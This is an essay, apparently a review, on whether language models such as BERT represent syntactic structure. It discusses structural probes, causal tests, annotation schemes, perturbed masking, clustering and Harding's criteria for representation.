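The article uses structural probing as its case study. If we identify the dependency tree that the probe produces with a property of the model's vehicles, we have to specify which property. It can't be a particular set of vectors, because very different lists of states give the same tree. The only property that all members of this class of lists are certain to share is that the probe's linear map B takes them to that tree.

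Every list of states has properties of this kind, for wrong trees as well as for the correct one. In the earlier example, the states for "She reads books" were (1, 0, −4) for "she", (0, 0, 7) for "reads" and (0, 1, 5) for "books". Three linear maps produce three different trees from these states.

| What the map keeps | she | reads | books | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first two numbers | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | she–reads, reads–books |
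| The first number plus twice the second | 1 | 0 | 2 | she–reads, she–books |
| The third number | −4 | 7 | 5 | reads–books, she–books |

These three trees are the only ones that can connect three words, if we ignore direction. The same states therefore belong to the class for the correct tree under one map and to the classes for the two wrong trees under the others. If belonging to such a class is enough to have a syntactic structure, the states have every possible structure at once. We can use the annotators' tree to choose a map, but the annotators are not part of the model.

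The same difficulty arises for noun phrases as for trees, since a linear probe can fit any labels on a small enough sample. A critic can therefore say that the probe has found "only" an equivalence class, meaning a set of model states that it gives the same label. The class is real, but any map from states to labels defines such classes, and such a map can always be constructed.

### Classes that must fit new sentences

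The example shows that the claim is trivial when the map B is chosen for a single sentence. Researchers make a stronger claim, because they fix B on one set of sentences and then test it on another, where it can fail. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered far fewer links from an untrained network than from BERT, a difference that would not exist if the claim were trivially true.

The fourth step of the argument is therefore wrong about any version of the sorting reading that requires a simple map to work on new text. Such a version is informative, and Hewitt and Manning's experiment supports it. Buder-Gröndahl can accept this and reply that it is a claim about decodability, which nobody disputes. If "represents" only means "is decodable by a linear probe", the longer phrase is clearer, because readers may take "represents" to mean something stronger. This reply is a good reason to change the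 wording, but by making it Buder-Gröndahl would give up the charge that the claim is trivial.

A probe can also pick up distinctions that its training labels don't mark. In *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, Kennedy took Hewitt and Manning's probe, trained on dependency trees, and applied it to sentences that have the same dependency tree but different structures in generative syntax, such as "The men wanted to leave" and "The men seemed to leave". In standard generative analyses, the subject of "to leave" in the first sentence is the silent pronoun PRO. In the second, "the men" starts out as the subject of "to leave" and moves to the front. A dependency tree of the spoken words doesn't show this difference, so if the probe's distances differ in the way that generative theory predicts, the probe can't have learned the difference from its labels. Kennedy interprets the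 results as evidence that the models capture the deeper structures.

*Probing Minimalist Phase Structure in LLMs* (2026) uses the same strategy for questions in which a word such as "who" has moved out of an embedded clause. Its three kinds of clause correspond roughly to the endings of "We considered her clever", "We considered her to be clever" and "We thought she was clever". In Chomsky's later theory, a phase is a stretch of structure that the grammar completes as a unit, and the three kinds differ in how many phase boundaries the question word crosses. The distances in Universal Dependencies (UD) are the same for all three, so the paper treats any difference in the probe's distances as a sign of structure beyond UD. Such a difference isn't enough to show this, because the clauses also have different verb forms, and the probe could respond to those.

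Such experiments make the class less arbitrary, because it has to extend correctly to cases not used to define it. They don't show whether anything besides the probe responds to the class.

### Classes that must do causal work

Philosophers of science face a version of this problem when they explain how maps and theories represent things. If similarity were enough for representation, almost everything would represent almost everything else. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, describes a common solution, in which similarity makes one thing only a potential representation of another. It becomes an actual representation when an agent or a causal mechanism picks out the relevant similarity and uses it.

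In a probing experiment, the researcher is the agent who picks out the resemblance between distances in activation space and distances in a tree, and who can use the model's states to learn about sentences. For the model itself to represent the tree, its later layers would have to use that resemblance.

The structural probe's formula makes this requirement more precise. If the model uses the class, a change to the states that alters Bh and leads to a different tree should alter the model's grammatical choices as the new tree predicts, such as whether it continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". Adding a vector v with Bv = 0 leaves the tree unchanged, so it should not alter those choices, although it may well alter others. This second condition may be too strict, because Arps and colleagues found that many parts of a state allow nearly the same sorting, so a model could use a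 copy of the information that B ignores.

A claim that includes this requirement is neither trivially true nor trivially false. Models can fail to meet it. Agarwal and colleagues found that probing results failed to predict grammatical performance, which is at least a warning that a model may not use the structure a probe can decode. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) describes how such a failure would look, suggesting that observers may find structured states in a network even though these states contain no constituents that are "causally responsible for the evolution of the system". Models could also meet the requirement, because nothing in the definition of a transformer prevents its later layers from depending on a grouping of this kind.

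Budding (2025) offers a reading along these lines in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, Davies holds that someone tacitly knows a rule if a single underlying state explains all the performances the rule covers. Suppose a model chooses the right verb after "she", "the dog" and "the old man in the park". It might use a separate mechanism for each kind of subject or one mechanism for all of them. If it uses one, the equivalence class helps explain the model's verb choices, because the members of the class are the states that engage that mechanism.

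The causal requirement is the most promising middle ground, and it considerably weakens the sixth step of the argument. But it doesn't guarantee that the common mechanism matches the linguist's noun phrase. A model could have one mechanism for subjects and another for objects, or could handle pronouns separately. We can use the causal requirement to identify which grouping the model uses, but we then have to find out whether that grouping should be called "noun phrase".

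### Whether there are only six readings

The second step, that no other readings exist, is hard to defend. The first step also forces a choice between content and vehicle, but in some representations a property of the vehicle also carries content. On a railway map, the order of the dots along a line is a property of the ink, and it also stands for the order of the stations. Similarly, distances between activation states are properties of the vehicles, and they could also stand for relations between words.

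This is the idea behind structural-correspondence accounts, which Williams applies to language models. On these accounts, a system of states represents a domain partly because relations among the states mirror relations in the domain. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* makes a more specific proposal for transformers, that directions in the space of vectors have content and so do distances between activations as an attention head computes them. These distances resemble those of the structural probe, but the model's own weights determine how attention compares two vectors, whereas the researcher trains B. A correspondence in the distances that attention computes would therefore be harder to dismiss as the probe's creation.

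Theories of how a state comes to be about something add a further choice to the six readings. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* surveys informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories (the last explain content by what a state has the function of indicating) and argues that language models meet key conditions of all four. These theories don't settle whether noun phrases are public, abstract or illusory. Someone with Devitt's view of noun phrases could accept any of the four, so there are many more than six possible combinations. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, we can't reject all talk of content in language models as trivially false. But they mainly ask whether the models have beliefs and desires, and a system could have states about Paris without having any about noun phrases.

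The vehicle readings also rest on a questionable assumption, that we can identify the vehicles before asking what structure they have. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue against Egan that vehicles may be as indeterminate as contents, because scientists' choices help determine which causal structures they pick out. They suspect that pragmatism about content leads to pragmatism about vehicles. Probing gives their argument some support, since one can take the vehicle of "noun phrase" in RoBERTa to be a whole state, a subspace of it, or any of several subsets of its numbers that a probe reads almost equally well. Evidence about what the model uses could narrow the choice, but might not reduce it to one.

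Buder-Gröndahl's argument can hold even if the list of readings is incomplete. Researchers would then have to state which of the additional readings they mean and what evidence it requires, and few probing papers do so.

### Experiments with an unsettled term

One might object that science rarely begins with settled definitions. Geneticists worked out the order of genes on fruit fly chromosomes decades before anyone knew what genes consist of. Their maps predicted which traits flies would inherit together, and these predictions held whatever a gene turned out to be. Similarly, the finding that one linear transformation recovers most dependency links from BERT's states is informative whatever "represent" means, because we can state it without using the word.

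The ambiguity causes problems when researchers use the finding to explain something else. For example, Manning and colleagues explain why language models do well on language tasks by claiming that BERT represents syntax trees. The probes support this claim on the sorting reading, but then it doesn't explain the performance. It could explain the performance on a causal reading, which the probes don't establish. The explanation seems to have support only if "represents" shifts from the sorting sense to the causal one.

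So we can run a probe before settling the term, but we need to settle it before drawing that kind of conclusion. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the wider debate, traces many disputes about these models to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. It argues that clarity about such background assumptions is necessary for progress but not sufficient. Likewise, once someone has specified a causal reading, we still need experiments to find out whether a given model satisfies it.

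### Language models as scientists' models

"Represent" has another sense, in which a model of the solar system represents the planets. Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models are scientific models of language in this sense. They argue from a list of theses about scientific models that they consider widely accepted. For instance, models simplify, and they can have "surplus structure", meaning parts that stand for nothing. A Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit treats the planet as a point and the Sun as motionless in space, and astronomers needn't believe either.

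Such a model can still capture the modal structure of its target. In Kepler's model, Venus orbits inside the Earth's orbit, so it must show a full set of phases, as the Moon does. Similarly, a language model that reliably continues "The keys to the cabinet" with a plural verb captures something about what English requires, not merely what people happened to write.

This sense of "represent" tells us little about the model's internal states. Even if RoBERTa as a whole represents English to a linguist, its noun-phrase class might be surplus structure. RoBERTa could also model English well without having such a class, just as the best geocentric models accurately predicted the positions of planets despite wrongly placing the Earth at the centre. Ladyman and Nefdt move between the two senses when they quote Millière's remark that causal interventions on language models help to establish that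 the models represent syntactic features. Such interventions are evidence about what internal states do, which is a separate question from whether a scientist can use the whole system as a model of English.

Some critics deny that the target is a language at all. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* calls the systems "corpus models", models of the collections of text on which developers train them. Ruyant reaches a related conclusion by asking what determines the target of a model, and considers three answers:

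- On content-views, the target is whatever the model resembles in the relevant respects. This makes it hard to explain how a model can be inaccurate.
- On intention-views, the user chooses the target. But someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, and the map doesn't come to represent Brussels as a result.
- On norm-views, which avoid both problems, the target depends on norms of appropriate use. These norms come from a model's makers, from institutions or from established practice.

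Ruyant concludes that language models represent a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions, which their developers construct. Developers remove duplicates, texts with blacklisted words and texts that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then often train the model further on predictions of how people would rate its answers. Because of these choices, the model reflects a standard of acceptable text rather than the structure of English.

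The conclusion fits chatbots better than the models in the classic probing studies. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia without any human ratings, and linguists have used it to investigate grammar for years. On a norm-view, that practice could make BERT a model of English syntax. Grindrod's defence of language models as scientific models lends some support to this, since a large collection of texts records a public language fairly directly. But a norm that entitles linguists to draw conclusions about English from BERT, if it exists, doesn't make any of BERT's states represent noun phrases for BERT.

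### Starting from the model instead

Buder-Gröndahl proposes that BERTology become more "LLM-first". Researchers would describe language models in terms drawn from the models, instead of borrowing structural descriptions that linguists developed for other purposes. They would first identify the groupings that matter in a model's processing, and only then ask whether any resembles a noun phrase.

A probe can find only what its labels describe. Rogers and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that many methods look for the structures annotated in treebanks, which gives the probe some extra knowledge. If a model groups words in a way that no treebank records, a probe for noun phrases will show a moderately good match with noun phrases and miss the actual grouping. Buder-Gröndahl has since found discrepancies between BERT and Universal Dependencies that have no counterpart in linguistic theory. *Your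 Theory Is Wrong* compares graphs built from models' vectors with formal descriptions of linguistic frameworks and likewise finds that no framework fits completely.

*Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations* (2022) gives examples of such groupings. Its method infers a set of hidden states from BERT's vectors and assigns each occurrence of a word to one of them, without training a probe on linguistic labels. Some of the inferred states matched existing annotations, such as grammatical categories. Three graduate students examined the states that didn't match and found that they also contained information about words, syntax or meaning. In BERT's input vectors, function words such as "the" largely gathered around the most common states. In the last layer, they were spread over all the states and mixed with content words. A state that groups "the" with certain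 nouns doesn't match any of the usual parts of speech, so researchers working from a list of standard labels would have had no reason to look for it.

The strongest reason against the proposal is that an explanation must use terms someone understands. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) defends research on language models partly by arguing that explanation is a form of compression, and that researchers can achieve it by borrowing concepts from neighbouring fields. A model's weights already describe it completely in its own terms, but they explain almost nothing to us. When we replace "noun phrase" with "state 417", we avoid a misleading name but lose everything the name would let us predict, such as which other expressions should behave the same way.

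Researchers also can't easily keep linguistic theory out of the analysis. The students who examined the unmatched states described them as lexical, syntactic or semantic, which are linguists' terms. The paper also chose among versions of its method by counting how many inferred states matched five kinds of existing annotation. It concedes that this introduces a slight bias, though a much weaker one than training five supervised probes would.

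LLM-first methods also have the equivalence-class problem. A clustering method partitions activation states just as a probe does, and changing the number of clusters or the distance measure changes the partition, so the method's designer chooses the classes instead of the annotators. To show that a cluster belongs to the model in any stronger sense, researchers need evidence that the model's later processing depends on it, just as they do for a noun-phrase probe.

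## Whether models group phrases as linguists do

We can't tell from a noun-phrase probe's score whether another category would fit the model's states better. Similarly, probes that score high on Universal Dependencies (UD) trees could score even higher on a rival scheme's trees.

The rival category may cover nearly the same examples. Compare noun phrases with expressions that can serve as a subject or an object:

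| Expression | Noun phrase | Can be a subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| the noise | yes | yes |
| her | yes | yes |
| leaving early | no | yes |
| that he left | no | yes |

"Leaving early" is the subject of "Leaving early annoyed her", just as "the noise" is the subject of "The noise annoyed her". But the main word of "leaving early" is a verb, and the Penn Treebank treats the phrase as a clause. Suppose RoBERTa put both phrases in one broader category, and 50 of 10,000 test words belonged to subjects like "leaving early". The mismatch would lower a noun-phrase probe's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The probe that Arps and colleagues trained was wrong on 9.3% of words, so a mismatch of this size could easily go unnoticed in its overall score.

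The probe's label for "leaving early" wouldn't show whether the model groups phrases as linguists do if similar phrases occurred in the probe's training data, because the probe would have learned from the annotators' labels to exclude them. Removing all such phrases from the training data and then checking how the probe classifies them would be more informative.

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer models and found that they focus too much on English, on BERT and on phenomena that are easy to test, such as parts of speech. Models handled these phenomena well, but performed worse and less consistently where syntax interacts with meaning, for example in linking "what" to the right verb in a question.

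### Comparing two annotation schemes

One way to reduce the dependence on a single set of labels is to train the same probe on two. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared UD with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). UD links content words directly to one another, while SUD gives more prominence to function words such as "has" and "from". In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", they differ on these words:

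| Word | Depends on, in UD | Depends on, in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| has | chased | none (root) |
| chased | none (root) | has |
| from | room | chased |
| room | chased | from |

The choice affects which phrases the tree contains. In SUD, "room" and everything that depends on it form the noun phrase "the room". In UD, they form "from the room", so the tree doesn't contain "the room" as a separate phrase.

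Kulmizev and colleagues trained structural probes on both schemes in 13 languages, using a multilingual BERT and separate ELMo models. On average, the probe attached more words correctly with UD, by three percentage points at BERT's seventh layer and by four when it used a weighted average of all layers. The difference was more than ten points in Italian and Japanese. In some layers, the probe was more accurate with SUD for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

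The advantage may come from the shape of UD's trees rather than from the way BERT groups words. SUD trees are taller, with an average of 5.9 links on the longest path from the root, compared with 4.2 for UD. Across languages, the difference in height correlated at 0.82 with UD's advantage. Full parsers, which could also adjust BERT during training, did almost equally well on both schemes (89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD). Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes are less accurate deep in a tree, so the probe may be better at recovering shallow trees. So we can't conclude that BERT groups "from the room" in preference to "the room".

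### Building trees without labels

Perturbed masking avoids training a probe altogether. It relies on BERT's original task, which is to predict words that a special mask token has replaced. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of each other word. For "The old dog chased a cat", the procedure is:

1. Mask "dog" and record the vector that BERT computes at that position. BERT now has to rely on the other words.
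2. Mask "old" as well, and record the vector at the position of "dog" again.
3. Measure the distance between the two vectors. This is the impact of "old" on "dog".
4. Repeat this for every ordered pair of words and put the results in a table.
5. Find the tree whose links have the greatest total impact.

In symbols, the impact of word j on word i is

f(i, j) = ‖H(x∖{i})_i − H(x∖{i, j})_i‖

where x∖{i} is the sentence with word i masked, and H(…)_i is BERT's vector at position i. A large impact of j on i counts as evidence that i depends on j.

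Wu and colleagues compared the resulting trees with UD trees for two sets of English sentences. They told the tree-building algorithm which word was the root, and did the same for the baselines. The scores are percentages of words attached to the right word:

| Method | Short newspaper sentences | Parallel UD treebank |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between vectors, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |
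| BERT, change in the correct word's probability, no crossing links | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| BERT, distance between vectors, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Each word depends on the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights, distance between vectors | 16.9 | 10.2 |

No probe was trained on the labels, so a probe that learned them can't explain the gap between trained and random BERT. But the best trees only modestly beat the chain in the fourth row, and the other two versions did worse than the chain on the parallel treebank. The method has no trained parameters, but its results depend on which impact measure and tree-building algorithm the researcher chooses. The algorithm also returns a tree for any table of impacts, so the tree doesn't show that BERT's own organisation is tree-shaped.

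They also used the impacts to find phrases. Their procedure splits a sentence into parts so that words affect one another strongly within each part and weakly across parts, then splits each part the same way until only single words remain. This recovered 44.6% of noun phrases, compared with 25.0% for a baseline that always branches to the right. The baseline recovered far more verb phrases, 71.8% against 47.0%, because English verb phrases usually extend to the right. This is some evidence that BERT treats the words of a noun phrase as a unit without any training on phrase labels, though the method missed more than half of the noun phrases.

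Some mismatches with UD are familiar to linguists. In "It closed on Sunday", perturbed masking makes "Sunday" depend on "on", while UD does the reverse. An older annotation scheme also makes "Sunday" depend on "on", and SUD generally treats prepositions this way. Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT "has learned its own syntax" instead of copying a human design. They also gave their trees to a sentiment classifier and found them at least as useful as trees from a standard parser. Structure that differs from a linguist's analysis can therefore be useful, although this test doesn't show that BERT itself uses it.

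Buder-Gröndahl (2024) also used perturbed masking and found discrepancies between BERT and UD. Unlike the one over "on Sunday", these have no counterpart in linguistic theory, so Buder-Gröndahl questions whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT at all.

The discrepancies count against the idea that BERT's predictions follow UD's links, but they are weaker evidence about whether BERT has syntactic categories. One word can help predict another for reasons other than syntax. In "The doctor's patient thanked the nurse", masking "doctor" could change the prediction at "nurse" because the words share a topic, though no syntactic scheme links them directly. BERT could therefore have a category for noun phrases and still produce strange trees if its predictions also draw on other information. The structural probe avoids this problem by selecting a subspace that fits syntax, but it needs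 linguists' labels to do so.

### Clusters and hidden classes

Clustering groups similar activation states, whereas perturbed masking finds links between words. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) sorted BERT's states for about 210,000 words from news sentences into 1,000 clusters. Their algorithm starts with every state in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that, when combined, least increase the spread within clusters. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 87.1% of them meaningful.

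Most of these clusters reflected meaning. The annotators used 174 labels, of which 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. For example, BERT's states separated land animals from sea animals, and decimals in percentages from decimals in sums of money. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing annotations, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. About 30% matched a part of speech, but only 6.3% matched a label for short phrases.

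The clusters show that linguists' phrase types aren't the most prominent way in which BERT's final states differ, but BERT may still have phrase categories. Dalvi and colleagues left out function words such as "the" and "of", which often mark where phrases begin, as well as words that occurred more than ten times. Their clustering also used all the numbers in each state. If meaning accounts for most of the differences between states, it will determine the clusters even when a smaller part of each state separates noun phrases cleanly.

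Latent subclass learning is a compromise between probing and clustering. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave a probe only yes-or-no labels, such as whether a string of words is a phrase, without saying what kind of phrase it is. The probe has to answer through 32 hidden classes, using the formula

P(yes) = σ(log Σ exp(W_i x))

Here x is a vector computed from the model's states for the string, W_i x is the score for hidden class i, and σ converts the total into a probability. A high score for any one class is enough for a "yes", so the probe can sort the positive examples into different classes without being given the linguist's names for them. Two more terms in the training objective favor using many classes and assigning each example clearly to one.

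Some of the hidden classes resembled familiar categories. In recognising names, dates and similar expressions, the probe found a clear class for people in ELMo and one for dates in BERT. It also grouped numbers up to about seven with words like "first" and "second", and larger numbers separately, a distinction the annotators hadn't made. For phrases, complete clauses tended to fall together, while verb phrases, prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses formed another group. Overall agreement with the annotators' phrase types was low, at 0.35 for BERT on a scale from 0 to 1.

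Michael and colleagues describe their test as highly specific but weak. When a familiar category appears, it is strong evidence, because the probe found it without labels for that category. Its absence means little, since a probe with 32 classes and one training objective can easily miss a grouping that the model's states would support. Annotators still have some influence, because they decide which strings count as phrases.

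### Sentences that look the same to a dependency probe

Kennedy compared structural-probe distances in pairs of sentences such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him", which have the same dependency tree. In the generative analysis, the clause after "wanted" has an extra layer of structure, so "they" should be further from the words in that clause than it is in the "seemed" sentence.

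Kennedy generated 33,120 such sentences and trained structural probes on eight models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The average distances were:

| Pair of words | Links in the dependency tree | After "seemed" | After "wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The columns include other verbs of the same two kinds. The first three distances are longer after "wanted", as the theory predicts. The last pair is a control, since both words are inside the embedded clause and the extra layer shouldn't separate them.

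The pattern was less consistent in individual models. The generative trees also predict a difference in the distance from "they" to "to", but only two of the eight models reliably showed one. Kennedy finds this puzzling and suspects that "to" carries too little meaning for its vector to reflect the structure well.

Meaning could also explain the main result. In "They wanted to annoy him", "they" refers to the people who want something and who would annoy him. In "They seemed to annoy him", they have only the second role, so "they" is more closely tied to "annoy". A linguist who rejects the extra layer could therefore also predict longer distances after "wanted". Kennedy acknowledges this possibility and replies that syntax and semantics can't be fully separated, in models or in people. That may be true, but then the experiment gives evidence of a distinction that UD omits without supporting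 the generative account of it in particular.

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations*, tested BERT on other structures that dependency trees don't distinguish. This work provided the model for a larger study, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, in which Yuanhao Chen and Peter Chin tested 13 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sets of three questions that differ in how many of Chomsky's phase boundaries "what" crosses. They compared two distances, one from "what" to the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and one from that subject to its verb:

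| Question | Phase boundaries crossed by "what" | "What" to subject | Subject to verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | baseline | baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | longer in 10 models | longer in all 13 |
| What did she think he ate? | 3 | longer in all 13 | shorter in all 13 |

The differences were modest, about 5 to 20% of the baseline distance. The word "to" could explain why "him" is further from "eat" in the second question, but not why "he" and "ate" are closer together in the third, since the subject and verb are adjacent in both the first and third questions. A rule that more structure means more distance would also predict the wrong direction for the third question.

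The questions contain different main verbs, so Chen and Chin also compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". In all 13 models, the subject was again closer to the verb in the version with "he ate". The main verb's meaning therefore can't be the whole explanation, but "he ate" still differs from "him to eat" in case, tense and the word "to".

To deal with these differences, they used activation patching, which replaces one of a model's activation states with the corresponding state from another sentence. For example, they ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and, without changing the words, replaced its state for "expect" with the state for "think" from a matching question. If the model's states follow phase structure, the replacement should move "him" away from "what" and towards "eat". Putting the state for "expect" into the question with "think"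 should do the opposite.

All four shifts went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models, and in 11 models at least one of the two replacements produced both predicted shifts. Swapping verbs of the same kind had no consistent effect. In some models a shift reversed, as in Qwen3-4B, where the state for a verb like "think" moved the subject and its verb apart. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for the exceptions. Their experiment shows that the main verb's state affects how the model arranges later words, but they leave open whether the model's predictions depend on that arrangement.

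The link to phase theory is looser than the link to the main verb. Phase theory restricts which operations a grammar can perform and doesn't cover distances between vectors, so Chen and Chin add the assumption that words in the same completed phase have closer vectors. In "he ate", a phase boundary separates the subject from the verb, which should increase the distance between them, but a larger phase contains both, which should reduce it. The theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so it could also have fit the opposite result. Chen and Chin call their explanation "one possible account".

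The UD labels may also not treat the questions alike. If "him" is analysed as the object of "expect", it is two links from "eat", while "he" is one link from "ate". Chen and Chin mention this analysis and report that an automatic parser gave the same subject–verb distance across the three questions in 98.8% of sets. But that parser uses its own annotation scheme, and the probes learned from the UD English Web Treebank. If the treebank attaches "him" to the main verb after both "see" and "expect", the probes could have learned from its labels to place "he" closer to "ate" than "him" is to "eat". But the same trees would also put "he" closer to "what" than "him" is, and the models showed the opposite, so the labels can't explain both results.

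### Theoretical categories, graded codes and rival summaries

Chen and Chin interpret their findings as evidence that models contain the kind of structure that formal syntax describes, and that probes for UD give only a lower bound on it. The results support the lower bound better than they support phase theory in particular. Several models distinguish sentences that a dependency tree doesn't, but traditional grammar also distinguishes "he ate" from "him to eat", because only the first has a tensed verb, and it does so without mentioning phases. An experiment could favour phase theory only if it used sentences on which the two accounts make different predictions.

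A second interpretation rejects sharp categories. Nastase, Zada and colleagues argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (*Neuron*, 2026) that both brains and language models hold all kinds of linguistic structure in a single high-dimensional space. Each unit responds to several properties at once, to varying degrees and depending on context. A model also handles rule-like patterns and exceptions in the same way. English speakers can say "He made her happy", "He made her sad" and "He drove her crazy", but not "He drove her sad". A linguist looks for a rule behind the contrast, but on this account a model just learns which combinations people use.

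Nastase and colleagues also argue that no formal test picks out nouns or subjects in every language, and that such categories may emerge from use. On this view, "the noise" would be a very good example of a noun phrase and "leaving early" a marginal one. The finer, overlapping groups that clustering finds are consistent with this view. High probe accuracy doesn't count against it, because a linear probe computes a graded score and then applies a threshold, which creates a sharp boundary even if the states vary continuously. We could learn more by checking whether the scores form two separate groups or a continuum with phrases like "leaving early" in the middle.

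A model could treat phrases categorically even if its states formed a continuum. The verb after "leaving early" has to be "is" or "are", and a model that reliably chooses "is" treats the phrase as a singular subject, however marginal the phrase's score.

Several grammatical theories may also summarise a model equally well. UD and SUD come close to this, since researchers convert UD treebanks into SUD automatically and full parsers learn both equally well. If we can recover one tree from a model's states, we can convert it into the other, so it may make little sense to ask which of the two the model really has. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary, goes further and objects to judging models by their fit to any particular theory. It concludes that if a model uses language well enough to pass the Turing test but doesn't conform to minimalist syntax, this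 counts against minimalist syntax.

That is a fair point about whether a model is useful for studying language, but it doesn't show how the model groups phrases. Theories are interchangeable summaries only where they agree, and they disagree about "leaving early". It belongs with "the noise" if the category is "possible subject", and with "left early" if the category is "phrase with a verb as its main word". A model could use the first grouping when choosing between "is" and "are", and the second when choosing between "early" and "quick" after "leaving". Each theory would then correctly describe part of the model's processing, and "noun phrase" would not exactly match either grouping.

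## What makes a state a representation: information, use and error

Even if we knew which grouping of phrases a model uses to choose its next word, we could still ask whether the states in that group are about noun phrases or are only a causal link between the text and the output. Philosophers have long asked the same question about brain states, and some have adapted their answers to language models by adding conditions that a mere class of correlated states wouldn't meet.

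### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from a kind of explanation that researchers often give. Suppose BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone might suggest that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb and so missed a one-word noun phrase. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for a state to represent "waltzes" as a verb, and for that representation to be wrong.

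Harding divides the model at one layer. The part below computes an activation state h from the text, and the part above computes the output from h. The model also has a task, which consists of a set of texts and a measure of how good each output is. There are three criteria for saying that the states at this layer represent a property:

| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The states carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new texts |
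| Use | The model uses this information for its task | Removing the information makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation | A state can be wrong about the property | Correcting a wrong state makes the output better |

The test for information is ordinary probing. A probe's expected loss, the cost in bits of sending a label with the probe's help, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the state, so

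I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

where Z is the label, H(Z) is our initial uncertainty about it and I(Z; h) is the information that the states carry. If half of all words are in noun phrases, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the states carry at least 0.8 bits. This criterion excludes little, since even an untrained model can meet it if the probe is powerful enough.

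To test for use, we change h during processing. Harding calls the required change an "ablate" intervention. It replaces h with a new state a(h) and has to meet two conditions:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe g for the property

D(q(h) ‖ q(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every plausible probe q for any other property

Here H is the entropy of the probe's output, which is highest when the probe gives every label the same probability. If a two-label probe's probability for "noun phrase" falls from 90% to 50%, its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. So the intervention must make one property harder to read and leave the others unchanged.

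Without the second condition, we could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", and this difference disappears when we remove the information about which nouns are singular. BERT may have been using number, but if our change also scrambled the information about sentence structure, the difference may have disappeared because BERT could no longer identify the subject.

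The output also has to get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it now gives each 50%, the change is what we would expect from a loss of information about number. If it now gives "was" 99%, we have disturbed something else.

The conditions cover every plausible probe because we don't know how the upper layers extract information from h, and each probe stands in for one way they might do so. Harding suggests using only linear probes that are no larger than necessary, but doesn't specify exactly which ones to include. In practice, researchers can train only some of these probes and control for only some other properties, so the evidence for a representation can be stronger or weaker.

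For misrepresentation, we need a "correct" intervention. It also has to leave other properties alone, but the condition on the property itself becomes

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

where p is the true distribution of labels. For "waltzes", p gives "noun" 100%, so the condition just means that every plausible probe now gives "noun" a higher probability than before. If BERT then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical, its original state misrepresented "waltzes". We couldn't run this test by copying in the state for "waltzes" from another sentence, because we would have to assume that the model had represented the word correctly there.

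A class of noun-phrase states could meet all three criteria. The hardest part of testing this would be changing whether a word counts as part of a noun phrase without changing related properties, such as whether the phrase contains a noun or can be a subject. Harding accepts that if we can't separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which of them the states represent. The criteria are meant to be part of a theory of representation, and they don't by themselves determine what a state represents.

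### From a probe to a corrected error

Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner adapt these tests in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They take the hypothesis that a model represents whether the subject noun phrase is singular or plural when it chooses a verb. For a subject like "the key to the cabinets", which should take "is", the procedure would be:

1. Train a probe to read the subject's number from the model's states, and check it on new sentences.
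2. Remove the information about number and leave other information intact. The model should stop making the verb agree with the subject.
3. Find a sentence where the unaltered model wrongly chooses "are", and check whether the probe reads its state as plural.
4. Shift that state until the probe reads it as singular, and see whether the model now chooses "is".

If correcting the model's state also corrects its verb, Millière and Buckner count this as "defeasible evidence" that the model chose the wrong verb because its state carried the wrong grammatical number. Millière describes a roughly similar experiment on an older recurrent network, in which correcting the states improved agreement.

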